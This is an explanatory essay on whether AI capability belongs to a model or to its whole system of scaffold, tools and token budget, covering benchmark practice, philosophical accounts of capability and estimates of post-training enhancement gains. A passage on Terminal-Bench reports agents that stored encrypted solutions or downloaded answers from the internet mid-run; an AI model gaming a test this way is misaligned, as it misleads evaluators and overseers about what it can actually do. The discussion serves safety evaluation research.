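# Does AI capability belong to the model or to the whole system? Evidence from scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and computing budgets

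## Models, scaffolds and capability scores

An AI model's capability is what it can do, as distinct from what it tends to do or what people use it for. Developers, researchers and governments mostly measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking each answer. They usually report the result as a single score for the model. But a language model on its own only turns text into more text. To repair a program or search the web, it needs other software to supply text, carry out the actions specified in its output and end the process. That software also affects the score, and researchers disagree about how much of the score to attribute to the model. This matters because developers and regulators use such scores to judge whether a model is dangerous.

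### One coding task, step by step

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights in two stages. In the first, more general stage, the model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. The result is called a base model. It continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Post-training is any training after that stage, such as training on examples of good answers or with rewards for correct ones. It changes the weights again, making the model follow instructions and output requests for actions in a format that other software can read. Most published scores are for models that have been through both stages. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks itself, tests the chat versions of models, not the base models.

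*How the agent loop works*, a documentation page from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a small worked example in which the task is to fix the failing tests in the file auth.ts.

The scaffold, which is the program around the model, first builds a prompt from the user's request, some standing instructions and a description of each tool. A tool is an action, such as reading a file or running a command, that the scaffold can carry out when the model requests it. The model replies with a request to run the project's tests. This request is only text in an agreed format, and the model cannot run the tests itself. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output (three failures) to the conversation and sends the conversation back. The model then requests the contents of two files, the code and its tests, and the scaffold supplies them. On the third turn, the model requests an edit and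 then another run of the tests, which all pass. Its next reply contains only a sentence reporting the fix, and this scaffold ends the loop when a reply contains no tool request.

Anthropic adds that a cap of two tool-using turns would have stopped the run before the edit. The same model would then have received a failing mark on the same task.

Scaffolds vary widely. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines, a single tool (a command line) and limits on cost and steps, while Anthropic's Claude Code has 43 tools. Even mini-SWE-agent includes design choices that could change a result. Its instructions require exactly one command per reply, and if a reply breaks the format, the scaffold sends back an error message and lets the model continue (Gulati, 2025, *Notes on mini-swe-agent*). A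 stricter scaffold could count the same mistake as a failed task.

Terminology varies between papers. Many call the scaffold a harness, but an "evaluation harness" is the software that hands out the tasks and marks the results. *Messier* (2026), a collection of test runs from many benchmarks, uses "agent" only for a model paired with a scaffold.

Models read and write text in tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. A token budget is the amount of text an agent may read and write on one task before the scaffold stops it. A long task uses up its budget quickly because the model keeps no memory between calls, so the scaffold resends the whole conversation every time. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, ten turns use 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 110,000 tokens, and a hundred turns use about 10 million. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR, an organisation that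 tests advanced models, gave Claude Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens and GPT-5 a budget of 16 million.

A system is the model together with its scaffold, tools and computing budget. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system. Its definition of a system, one or more models combined with other components, does not mention the computing budget. The two-turn cap in Anthropic's example is a good reason to include the budget.

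Elicitation is the effort a tester makes to get a model's best performance on a task. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's safety framework, under which elicitation includes extra training, optimised prompts, several copies of the model working together and any helpful tool. Under the same framework, testers should allow for the resources that likely misusers would have.

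### How a benchmark score comes about

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 repair tasks from the issue lists of 12 real Python projects. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes one way of running it. The prompt contains the issue, the repository, the tools, the token budget and an instruction not to change the tests. The scaffold is a simple loop that gives the model a command line and two file-editing tools, and shows it the remaining budget after every turn. A model that exceeds 2 million fresh tokens or 20 million cached ones (repeated text that the provider has already processed) has to submit whatever it has. The model has no network access, and Epoch AI deletes each project's later history so that the model cannot look up the human fix. The project's own tests then run on the altered code. As Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains, a solution counts only if it makes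 the failing tests pass without breaking others. The score is the share of tasks solved.

Some of these choices hardly affect the score. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they do not run reliably on its machines. Leaving the same tasks out of another group's results for GPT-5 Mini lowers the score from 59.9% to 59.8%. Other choices matter a lot. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits and re-ran key models, and their scores rose significantly. Its default graph now shows only results from after the upgrade. Because all three things changed at once, these results don't show which changes raised the scores.

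SWE-bench Verified is also now a poor guide to how good a model is, though it is still useful for showing how a score comes about. Epoch AI labels it "Flawed" and has estimated that 5–10% of its tasks contain errors. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on it. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that all the models OpenAI examined had seen some of the problems and solutions in training.

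Very little of that procedure is published with the score. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that each step between task and score (building the context, calling tools, reading the output, retrying, summarising, stopping) is a decision about the scaffold, while the published figure "records the model and elides the rest".

It is harder to say how bad the omissions are. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, began with two reports that differed by about ten points on SWE-bench Verified for nominally the same model. The reports had used different scaffolds, one of which had since changed version, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi could not tell which report to cite. They then checked twelve well-known benchmark papers, eight of them about agents, for details such as scaffold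 version, prompt, tools, stopping rule, passes per task, date and cost. None of the eight agent papers gives the cost of running the models in a usable form. None fully specifies its scaffold either, but the standard is severe. Full marks require an exact digital fingerprint of the software environment, and seven of the eight earned half marks. A single auditor scored everything in one pass. The audit also covered only the papers that introduced the benchmarks, and later reports of model results may well disclose more.

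The same agent can get different scores depending on how many attempts it is given and how the tester counts successes. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 75% of the time. If the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding on all three of three attempts is about 42%, as Anthropic calculates, and its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. All three figures are correct, but a reader cannot interpret any of them without knowing which rule the tester used.

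Some choices outside the scaffold also affect scores. Providers can update a model without announcing it, so the same name may refer to different weights from one month to the next. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that companies hosting open models sometimes cut answers short. The developer MiniMax has reported a difference of 23 percentage points on one benchmark between its own programming interface and the standard one. Anthropic found that when memory is limited, a brief spike in use can end a run that would otherwise have succeeded.

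In the extreme case, a system can score almost as well without a language model. On one benchmark examined in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), a rule-based program scored 96.8, against 97.5 for agents built on two leading models.

### Four ways to raise a score

Once a base model exists, there are four ways to get a higher score out of it.

1. Write better prompts. On simple question-and-answer tests this now does little for models that reason at length before answering. Epoch AI varied the prompt and the randomness setting for one such model on 198 hard science questions and got averages from 74% to 80%, a spread no wider than chance would produce. Prompts can matter more when an agent has to work through many steps.
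2. Supply more tools or a better scaffold. A model that can run the tests learns whether its repair worked, and one that cannot has to guess. On SWE-bench Verified a change of scaffold alone moves GPT-5 by up to 11 percentage points, by Epoch AI's account.
3. Allow more computing per task. The agent can take more turns, reason longer before each one, or try again from the start. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, warn that many tests give a model a modest token budget and one chance to submit, so that a failure may only mean the budget ran out. Their own budgets were ten to a thousand times the usual ones.
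4. Train the model further, on examples from the field in question or with rewards for success. A developer might take a general model and train it on a large collection of medical scans.

Only further training changes the weights. The other three leave the model exactly as it was and alter what surrounds it.

In practice the four are hard to separate. A large token budget helps little if the scaffold stops after fifty turns, or if the conversation grows longer than the model can read at once. McFadyen and colleagues therefore changed their scaffold to replace older parts of the conversation with a summary, so that the model could use more computing. It can also be unclear how much computing a test used. Developers sell their models with settings for how long to reason, and *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project that runs many agents on shared benchmarks, notes that OpenAI does not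 publish the token budgets behind its settings.

The line between scaffold and weights can also move from one generation to the next. In a survey of agent design, *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe how developers increasingly train models in planning, tool use and error-checking, which earlier designs left to the surrounding program.

Still, the weights are a useful boundary between the model and the rest of the system, because changing them requires more access. Anyone with ordinary access to a model can rewrite the prompt, build a better scaffold or pay for more tokens. Changing the weights requires a copy of them, or a developer who offers further training as a service. And because prompts and scaffolds keep improving and token budgets keep growing after a model's release, the model can score higher a year later with the same weights.

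### Capability figures and danger thresholds

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines capabilities as what something can do, and how competently, "in specific conditions", but leaves open whose conditions should count. Experiments can check whether models keep the same order in every scaffold, and whether each model's scores level off as testers try harder. If either is true, a single capability figure for a model alone could still be useful.

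A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, for example in hacking or weapons-making, at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. If a test underestimates a model that belongs above the threshold, the developer can release it without those safeguards, and someone with a better scaffold or more money for tokens may then get it to do what the testers did not. Testers therefore need to know how much elicitation they must do before a failure is good evidence that the model cannot do the task.

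## What it would mean for a capability to belong to a system

When an agent fails a hacking test, the tester learns that one model did not succeed with one scaffold and one token budget. How far that result extends to other scaffolds and budgets depends on what the capability belongs to. Some researchers attribute capability to the whole system, while others attribute it to the model and treat the scaffold as a way of bringing it out. One could also treat capability as a relation between a model and the conditions it runs under, in which case the model has no single level of capability of its own.

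### The scaffold as controller

Zhang and colleagues draw on control engineering to argue that capability belongs to the system. They write an agent's loop, like the one in the auth.ts example, in symbols. At step t, the run has a state, s_t, which is the whole conversation so far plus any stored memory. The model receives only the part of the state that the scaffold selects, c(s_t), and returns an action, a_t. The scaffold then filters the result and builds the next state.

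Zhang and colleagues call the model an open-loop policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions that has no feedback of its own. The scaffold is the controller that closes the loop. They name three quantities that govern long runs:

- Stability is whether the run, on average, gets no further from its goal at each step.
- Context drift is how far the text in front of the model has moved from the task-relevant text it started with.
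- Control lag is the number of steps between the scaffold detecting a fault and a correction reaching the model.

In their account, all three belong to the scaffold. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but the response to a mistake improves only when someone improves the scaffold.

This is right about control lag, which their definition ties to the scaffold alone, but doubtful for the other two. The next state depends on the model's action, so a model that misreads error messages can make a stable loop unstable. Engineers who check a loop's stability look at both the controller and the thing it controls. Drift also depends on the model, because much of the text that piles up in a conversation is the model's own output. The argument does establish that a model can't recover from its errors without feedback, but recovery also requires a competent model.

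Zhang and colleagues also make a weaker claim than the pure system view. They restrict their thesis to long tasks and models of similar strength, where scores in their experiment varied more with the scaffold than with the model. They consider the objection that separating the model from the scaffold is artificial because people only ever use them together. They accept this for deployment, but reply that anyone comparing models has to isolate the model's contribution. They argue that readers treat one published score as a fact about the model, about progress on the benchmark and about the agent, when only the reading about the agent is well defined.

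*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) defines a capability as a functional ability of a system, which may come from a model, a tool, a software service or a process with human help. It uses the term "joint emergence" for two components that together produce an ability neither has alone. An example would be a model that can write an attack program but not run it, combined with a command line that can run programs but not write them.

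### Competence and performance

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) defend the model view in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They imagine Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries but makes mistakes in a badly lit room. His performance has dropped, but his competence hasn't, because it depends on what is in his head and not on the lighting. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core function, which takes a list of tokens and gives a score to every possible next token. They treat everything else as background conditions, like the lighting in Kevin's room. These conditions include the prompt, the rule for picking a token from the scores, the tools, and even the software that cuts text into tokens. On their view, a better scaffold improves the model's performance without changing its capability.

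On their definition, a model can do X if there are some background conditions in which it reliably succeeds across a range of X tasks whenever it "tries". An output counts as an attempt at X if the best explanation of it is that it was directed at X. Their behavioural test for this is that the output should change when the task changes in a way that matters to X, and stay the same when only the wording changes. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 to everything and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but the model still answers 57 if the user changes 23 to 24, so it wasn't adding. The same test can detect a model that has memorised a benchmark, since memorised answers fail on new versions of the tasks.

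Harding and Sharadin call their boundary around the model "largely conventional". They suggest that whatever stays fixed in every evaluation of a model may as well count as part of it. When scaffolding is complex enough, for instance when it chains many model calls, they would call the result a new model. Moving the boundary outwards can therefore turn their position into the system view. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) repeats their definition but applies it to a machine learning "system".

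The convention has some merit, though, because the weights are what a developer releases and what a thief would copy, and they stay the same when the scaffold changes. The scaffold also makes little difference in some comparisons. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, the scaffolds their developers had optimised for them, and found no significant improvement over its own general-purpose scaffolds in the length of task the models could complete. If scores barely change between competent scaffolds, it is reasonable to say that the model can or can't do the task, and leave out the scaffold.

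### Capability as a relation

Zhang and colleagues write B(M, H) for the benchmark score of model M in scaffold H. Adding the token budget T gives B(M, H, T). On the relational view, this function is all there is to know about capability. Water likewise has no boiling point independent of air pressure. It boils at 100°C at sea level and at about 93°C at 2,000 metres, and people quote 100°C because they have agreed on a standard pressure.

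A defender of the model view could answer that a model's capability has an upper limit, and that conditions only affect how close the model gets to it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) takes roughly this position. It describes capabilities as having "some absolute limit" and says that how close a system comes to that limit depends partly on its affordances, which are its resources and opportunities for affecting the world, such as internet access.

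Some affordances raise the limit on what a system can do. *LLM Capability Limits* (Liu, 2026) mathematically separates two things that can raise a score. Information and tools determine which decision rules a system could ever carry out, and the budget determines how many of those rules it can carry out in practice. Suppose two software projects differ only in a configuration file that an agent can't open, and each project needs a different fix. The agent has to treat the two alike however many tokens it uses, so it can be right at most half the time over the pair. Letting it open the file removes that limit.

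Liu also proves that a change to a system can raise what it could eventually do while lowering what it can do within a fixed budget. The smallest example involves two random bits, where the correct answer is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The older system sees only one bit, so it can do no better than guessing. It always answers 0 and is right half the time. The newer system sees both bits, so with enough resources it could always be right. But under the same budget as the older system, the only rule it can run gives the opposite of the correct answer, so it is always wrong. In a milder, more realistic case, a new search tool might add so many pages of results to the conversation that an agent runs out of tokens on tasks it used to finish. Which of two systems ranks higher can therefore depend on T as well as H, and anyone stating a ceiling for the model alone has to specify which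 information and tools it assumes.

### Three candidate figures for a model

A function with three inputs is awkward to put on a leaderboard or in a regulation. There are at least three ways to reduce it to one number per model.

1. The reference score is B(M, H₀, T₀), where every model runs in the same scaffold H₀ with the same budget T₀.
2. The average score is the mean of B(M, H, T) over a stated set of scaffolds and budgets.
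3. The best score is the highest value of B(M, H, T) over a stated set.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) uses a similar average, but over prompts instead of scaffolds. It counts a capability as present if the model's mean performance over a range of questions and prompts is clearly above a baseline and stays there when the wording changes slightly. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) likewise defines capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items, so one failed item is not enough for a diagnosis. Harding and Sharadin favour the best score. To compare two models fairly, they would test each under the conditions that suit it, even if those conditions differ.

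An invented example shows how the figures can disagree. Two models each run in two scaffolds, with the same token budget throughout.

| | Model A | Model B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold 1 | 40 | 50 | B |
| Scaffold 2 | 70 | 60 | A |
| Average | 55 | 55 | Neither |
| Best | 70 | 60 | A |

If scaffold 1 is the reference scaffold, B is the more capable model. The two models tie on average score, and A has the higher best score. These rankings differ without any measurement error. The tie depends on giving the two scaffolds equal weight. If scaffold 2 gets more than half the weight, A has the higher average.

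The disagreement comes from pair effects, the part of a score that depends on how well a particular model and scaffold suit each other. Averaged over the two models, scaffold 1 gives 45 and scaffold 2 gives 65. The models have equal averages, so if the effects of model and scaffold simply added up, both models would score 45 and 65. Each actual score is 5 points away from that. Without pair effects, the gap between the models would be the same in every scaffold, and all three figures would show that gap. The ranking depends on the choice of figure only when different models lead in different scaffolds, because a model that leads in every scaffold also leads on all three figures.

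The choice of scaffold can change which of two models scores higher. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data, and the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* project ran it with a standard scaffold called CORE-Agent. On the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 51% in CORE-Agent and the newer Opus 4.5 scored 42%. In Claude Code, Opus 4.1 scored 42% and Opus 4.5 scored 78%. The older model therefore ranks higher if CORE-Agent is the reference scaffold, but the newer one ranks higher by average score (60% against 47%) and by best score (78% against 51%). These are single runs on 45 tasks. The older model's four-task lead in CORE-Agent could be luck, but the newer model's 16-task lead in Claude Code is too large to be luck. The leaderboard also shows 95.5% for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code after hand-checking, but the other scores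 did not get the same correction, so they aren't comparable with it.

Kapoor (2025), in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, writes that the project had assumed a "loose coupling" between models and scaffolds, which would let one scaffold work for all models. He is unsure why the assumption failed. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed low-level instructions, which had worked for weaker models, may hinder stronger ones.

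Each figure suits a different purpose. A reference score gives a clean ranking, but as Zhang and colleagues point out, only for that scaffold. An average is the score someone could expect from a scaffold picked at random from the set. Hardly anyone picks scaffolds that way, but a model with a high average at least doesn't depend on one scaffold that happens to suit it. The best score is the natural one for judging danger, because it shows what a determined user could get. However, it tends to be too high. If a model's true score is 50 in each of ten scaffolds, and each measurement has a standard error of 3 points, the highest of the ten measurements will average about 54.6. A tester can avoid this bias by choosing the scaffold on some of the tasks and reporting the score on the rest.

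### Crediting a gain to the model or the scaffold

A scaffold that contains the answers is the clearest case of a gain that doesn't come from the model. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, removed an agent called OB-1 from its leaderboard because the developer had stored encrypted solutions inside the program. Another agent, ForgeCode, began its runs by writing a file of notes, and in several runs it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in that file. Terminal-Bench changed the scores for those runs to zero. Its rules now treat giving an agent information about specific tasks as cheating.

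That rule works for answer keys but is harder to apply to ordinary scaffolds. An instruction to run the tests before finishing is general advice. But if a benchmark takes many of its tasks from one popular web framework, a list of that framework's common faults is somewhere between advice and an answer. One check is to put a much weaker model in the same scaffold. If the score hardly falls, most of it came from the scaffold, as with the rule-based program that nearly matched two leading models on one benchmark. Harding and Sharadin's test also helps, because a stored solution stops working when the task changes.

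If a scaffold helps only strong models, the difference in gains must come from the models, apart from chance, because the scaffold is the same program in every run. That makes it hard to credit the scaffold with the whole gain. In the CORE-Bench results, the gains also differed between models, but they didn't neatly follow the models' strength. Moving from CORE-Agent to Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's score by 36 points, Sonnet 4.5's by 18 and Sonnet 4's by 13, but lowered Opus 4.1's by 9, although Opus 4.1 had been the best of the four in CORE-Agent. If Kapoor's guess about tuning is correct, some of the 4.5 models' contribution is familiarity with one scaffold. That familiarity belongs to the model because it is in the weights, but it isn't skill at reproducing scientific papers.

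*SemaClaw* (2026) asks how much model capability a given level of system behaviour needs, and whether a better scaffold can reduce that amount. If it can, the model and scaffold are substitutes, and a cheap model in a good scaffold may match an expensive one in a poor scaffold. If the best models gain most from good scaffolds, the two are complements, and there may be no correct way to divide the credit between them, because the gain appears only when both are good.

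### Which methods count

Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, a model has an ability if there are some background conditions in which it succeeds. The definition covers all possible conditions, including scaffolds that nobody has written yet, but their testing procedure covers only "several". One success can therefore show that a model has an ability, but a model that fails every test might still have it.

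Their requirement that the model must be trying rules out the most trivial conditions, such as a prompt that contains the answer for the model to repeat, but it doesn't limit the budget. Suppose a model makes a real attempt at a programming task each time and succeeds once in a thousand attempts. A scaffold that runs the tests and restarts after each failure would give it a 99.3% chance of success within 5,000 independent attempts. With no limit on attempts, almost any model that sometimes succeeds would have a best score close to 100% on tasks that a program can check. A best score therefore means little unless the tester states which scaffolds, tools and budgets were allowed.

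Once the set of methods is fixed, the best score is as definite as the other two figures. Adding methods to the set can raise the true best score but never lower it. This matters for safety because the best score over today's methods is therefore a floor for what the same weights could do with those methods and any later ones. The relational view is correct that nothing in the model determines which methods belong in the set, but the purpose of the test can. If the concern is a criminal group with a certain budget, the set should contain what such a group could build or buy.

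Further training needs separate treatment because it changes M itself. If training turns M into M′, the new score is B(M′, H, T), which strictly belongs to a different set of weights. Harding and Sharadin accept this and speak of two models. They add that if very little training is enough to produce an ability, this is indirect evidence that the original model already had it, and that the amount of computing needed might measure how hard the ability was to bring out. How often training creates an ability rather than uncovering one is an empirical question. Either way, a gain from a scaffold shows that these weights can do the task, while a gain from training shows that someone who can train the weights can make a model that does it. Both conclusions are needed for a safety decision if outsiders can train the model.

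### What carries over from the argument about safety

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, make an argument about safety that resembles the system view of capability. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email can be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline with a request to open an attachment. The harm is in the attachment, which the model never sees, so the model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Disinformation is similar, because someone can ask a model for accurate news summaries and add misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse should mostly be outside the model, for example in email scanners. They limit the argument mainly to misuse and allow a few exceptions, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, where the output is harmful however it is used.

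Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or its deployment, and he objects to blanket statements that exclude either. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly discuss what makes a use harmful, and they also say that aligning models and testing them for misuse are not useless. O'Keefe discusses where to act. His point seems strongest for models that other people can copy. Harding and Sharadin discuss a perfect filter that blocks every harmful output. The model and filter together lack the harmful ability, but the model still has it, so anyone who runs the weights without the filter can use it. A change to the weights is included in every copy made afterward, at least until someone trains it away.

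The phishing argument about harm does not carry over to capability. An attachment can make an email part of a crime, but it doesn't affect the model's ability to write a convincing email.

Their discussion of biological weapons applies better here. They argue that information about pathogens is already easy to find, and that the hard parts are getting materials, growing cells in a laboratory and spreading the result. The ability to carry out such an attack belongs to people, equipment and a model together, and a model's score on biology questions measures only a small part of it. So they want testers to build complete attack systems, such as one that collects information from social media, writes the phishing email, takes over the account and hides the traces. They add that developers have little reason to build the most powerful version, because doing so might reveal a danger they can't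 prevent. They are asking for what capability testers call stronger elicitation, and warning that developers may not be relied on to do it.

Claims about safety and capability also need different evidence. One scaffold with which a model succeeds reliably under allowed conditions is enough to prove that it is capable, but serious harm in any context where people will use it refutes a claim that it is safe. A judgment that a model falls below a danger threshold is a claim of inability, and it has the same form as a safety claim because it is true only if the model fails with every combination of scaffold and budget that the relevant people could use. If it is true, the model is safe in this one respect wherever its weights end up. Testers can run only some of those combinations, so they have to estimate how much higher the model would score with the others.

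## Early estimates of what can be added after training, 2023–2024

Two early studies tried to measure how much people could add to a model after its initial training. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, collected published results for about fifteen techniques. They concluded that cheap additions often help as much as using at least five times as much computing for training. In March 2024 METR ran an experiment on GPT-4. Most of the improvement came from OpenAI's post-training, and METR's work on the scaffold added little. The models in both studies are now several generations old, so the figures are out of date. But later estimates reuse Davidson and colleagues' measure, and the apparent disagreement between the two studies still matters for safety testing.

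### Training computing as a common unit

Davidson and colleagues use "post-training enhancement" for any technique that improves performance after initial training, whether or not it changes the weights. They sort enhancements into five kinds: tool use, prompting, scaffolding, solution selection (producing several answers and choosing one to submit) and data generation (producing more or better examples for fine-tuning, a short round of further training). The kinds overlap because many agent scaffolds also produce several solutions and select one.

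Comparing enhancements is difficult because researchers test them on different benchmarks. Ten more points on a mathematics exam may be a bigger or smaller advance than ten more points on a general knowledge quiz. Davidson and colleagues therefore convert every improvement into the extra training computing that would have produced it. They call the result the compute-equivalent gain and calculate it in four steps:

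1. Take a model trained as efficiently as possible with an amount of computing C, and measure its score p without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score p* of the same model with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training computing that a model would need to reach p* without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Published results rarely include enough models for step 3, but they sometimes include a small model with the enhancement that beats a larger model without it. The larger model's training compute is then less than C′, so dividing that compute by the smaller model's training compute gives a minimum for the gain.

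One of their examples is verification, a 2021 technique for solving mathematical word problems. Researchers had a model write 100 solutions to each of 7,500 practice problems, then trained a copy of it, the verifier, to predict which solutions were correct. In the test, the original model wrote 100 solutions to each new problem, and the system submitted the one the verifier rated highest. A version of GPT-3 with between six and seven billion weights and a verifier beat the 175-billion-weight version without one. Both versions were trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so their training computing was proportional to their size. The larger one had used about 26 times as much, so the gain from verification was equivalent to increasing training computing by a factor of more than 26.

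Training the verifier took little computing. It processed 100 solutions to each of 7,500 problems, at about 200 tokens per solution. That comes to 150 million tokens, or 0.05% of what the original model had processed in training. To answer a question, the system wrote 100 solutions and rated each one, which took about 200 times the computing of a single answer. Computing per token is roughly proportional to a model's size, so the small model with its verifier used nearly eight times as much computing per question as the large model answering once. Even so, the system would have to answer several hundred million questions before this extra computing used up what was saved in training.

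The table gives one example of each kind, with costs as Davidson and colleagues estimated them.

| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of initial training | Running cost, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use five tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | 1 |
| Prompting | Chain of thought, which gets the model to reason in steps | Over 9 on several benchmarks | None | 10 |
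| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches a tree of possible actions | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 |
| Solution selection | Verification | Over 26 on word problems | About 0.05% | 200 |
| Data generation | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on easier benchmarks, over 67 on hard mathematics | About 10% | 1 |

Epoch AI's summary of the same name gives typical gains as 5 to 20 times in its opening lines and 5 to 30 times later. One-time costs were usually below 1% of the original training cost and never above about 10%. Running costs often stayed the same but sometimes rose about a hundredfold.

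Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million for the computing used to train GPT-4. A one-time cost of 0.1% of that would be $50,000, which a small company or a criminal group could afford. They therefore warn that rules aimed only at large training runs would miss many improvements. They also recommend that developers test models with the best enhancements available, treat the result as a lower bound and keep a "safety buffer" for enhancements still to come. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) repeated that actors with few resources could improve models in this way.

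These figures cover computing but not labour. An improved verifier took only about 0.001% of the computing used in the original training, but people had to judge 800,000 reasoning steps. At five seconds each, that would take about 1,100 hours.

### Why the large figures are unreliable

Most of the gains apply to particular tasks. Toolformer did not improve noticeably at translation, even though it could use a translation system. InstructGPT, OpenAI's method of training GPT-3 to follow instructions, had a gain of over 3,900 when human judges compared answers, over 130 on three language benchmarks and none on many other benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the first figure overstates the improvement, because InstructGPT was trained directly to please human judges.

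Selection also pushes the estimates up. Researchers who invent a technique tend to publish results on benchmarks where it does well, and when a benchmark offered several pairs of models to compare, Davidson and colleagues normally kept the pair with the highest gain. The "5 to 20 times" estimate is therefore closer to what a technique typically adds on a favourable task than to what it typically adds across all tasks.

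The estimated gain from chain of thought depends heavily on the model used for comparison. Chain of thought improved a 62-billion-weight version of Google's PaLM more than growing it to 540 billion weights would have, which implied a gain of about 9. But the largest PaLM had received too little training for its size, so it was easy to match. Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with a family of models that had probably been trained more efficiently, and got gains of only 1.2 to 2 on seven of eight benchmarks. The drop may be partly because the second set of tasks involved less mathematics. On the eighth benchmark, the larger model happened to score lower than the smaller one, so the calculation gave a meaningless gain of 0.05.

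Other estimates depend on extending a curve, usually on the assumption that a score rises by a fixed number of points each time training computing grows by a fixed factor. In the case of the improved verifier, a model with 200 times the training computing scored 20 points higher, while the verifier added 8 points. The verifier's gain is therefore equivalent to multiplying training computing by 200^(8/20), or about 8. This estimate is reasonable because 8 points lies inside the measured range.

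The same method is much less reliable outside that range. LATS added 39 points on a question-answering benchmark, but the only two unenhanced models available, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, were 15 points apart. With an assumed tenfold difference in training computing between them, the gain is equivalent to multiplying training computing by 10^(39/15), or about 400. If the two models had been 10 points apart, the estimate would have been about 8,000. The highest estimate, for a mathematics model called Minerva with majority voting, was 1,200,000. When extra training barely raises a score, the method equates any other improvement with a very large increase in training computing. Davidson and colleagues regard some of these figures as implausible.

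The measure doesn't work for most scaffolds, because no amount of training lets a bare model run code or browse the web, and so no value of C′ exists. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing one agent scaffold with another instead, but they found little data for this. LATS is the only scaffold for which their summary gives a figure. Their study therefore provides the least evidence about scaffolds, the kind of enhancement that matters most for the dispute between the model view and the system view.

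The gain can also vary with the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore replaces the single multiplier with one that depends on the computing used in training. When it compared a modern Transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design, the gain rose from 6.3 times to 26 times as training computing grew thirtyfold. That comparison concerns training methods, but Davidson and colleagues saw the same problem with enhancements, because chain of thought usually helped larger models more.

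### Can the gains be multiplied?

If enhancements worked independently, a 20-fold gain and a 9-fold gain would combine into a 180-fold gain. Davidson and colleagues doubt that they work this way, because two techniques may fix the same mistakes. Few of their sources had tested enhancements both separately and together. The work on AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, came close. Researchers added six techniques one after another, and the share of problems solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, although three of the six additions slightly lowered it.

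Lifland, Becker and Campos (2024), in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, tried to estimate how quickly the combined gain grows. They were working on risk assessments for SaferAI, an organisation concerned with AI risk, and wanted to know how dangerous a stolen or openly released model might become as people add to it. They arranged enhancements by date, reduced each gain to a guess at its value for an "average task", and kept a running total for each of the five kinds. To combine the totals, they sorted them from largest to smallest and used the formula

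C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴).

M is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how well the kinds combine. At 0 only the largest total counts, and at 1 all five multiply in full. Lifland and colleagues chose 0.6 and called the choice arbitrary.

The combined gain depends heavily on the choice of M. Their running totals for late 2023 were 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16. The formula gives a combined gain of about 45,000 with M at 0.6, about 1,200 with M at 0.3 and about 2.4 million with M at 0.8. Multiplying the five totals together gives about 860 million. Their estimate of the yearly trend varies less, from fourfold to fortyfold a year as M goes from 0.3 to 0.8, and is about tenfold with M at 0.6.

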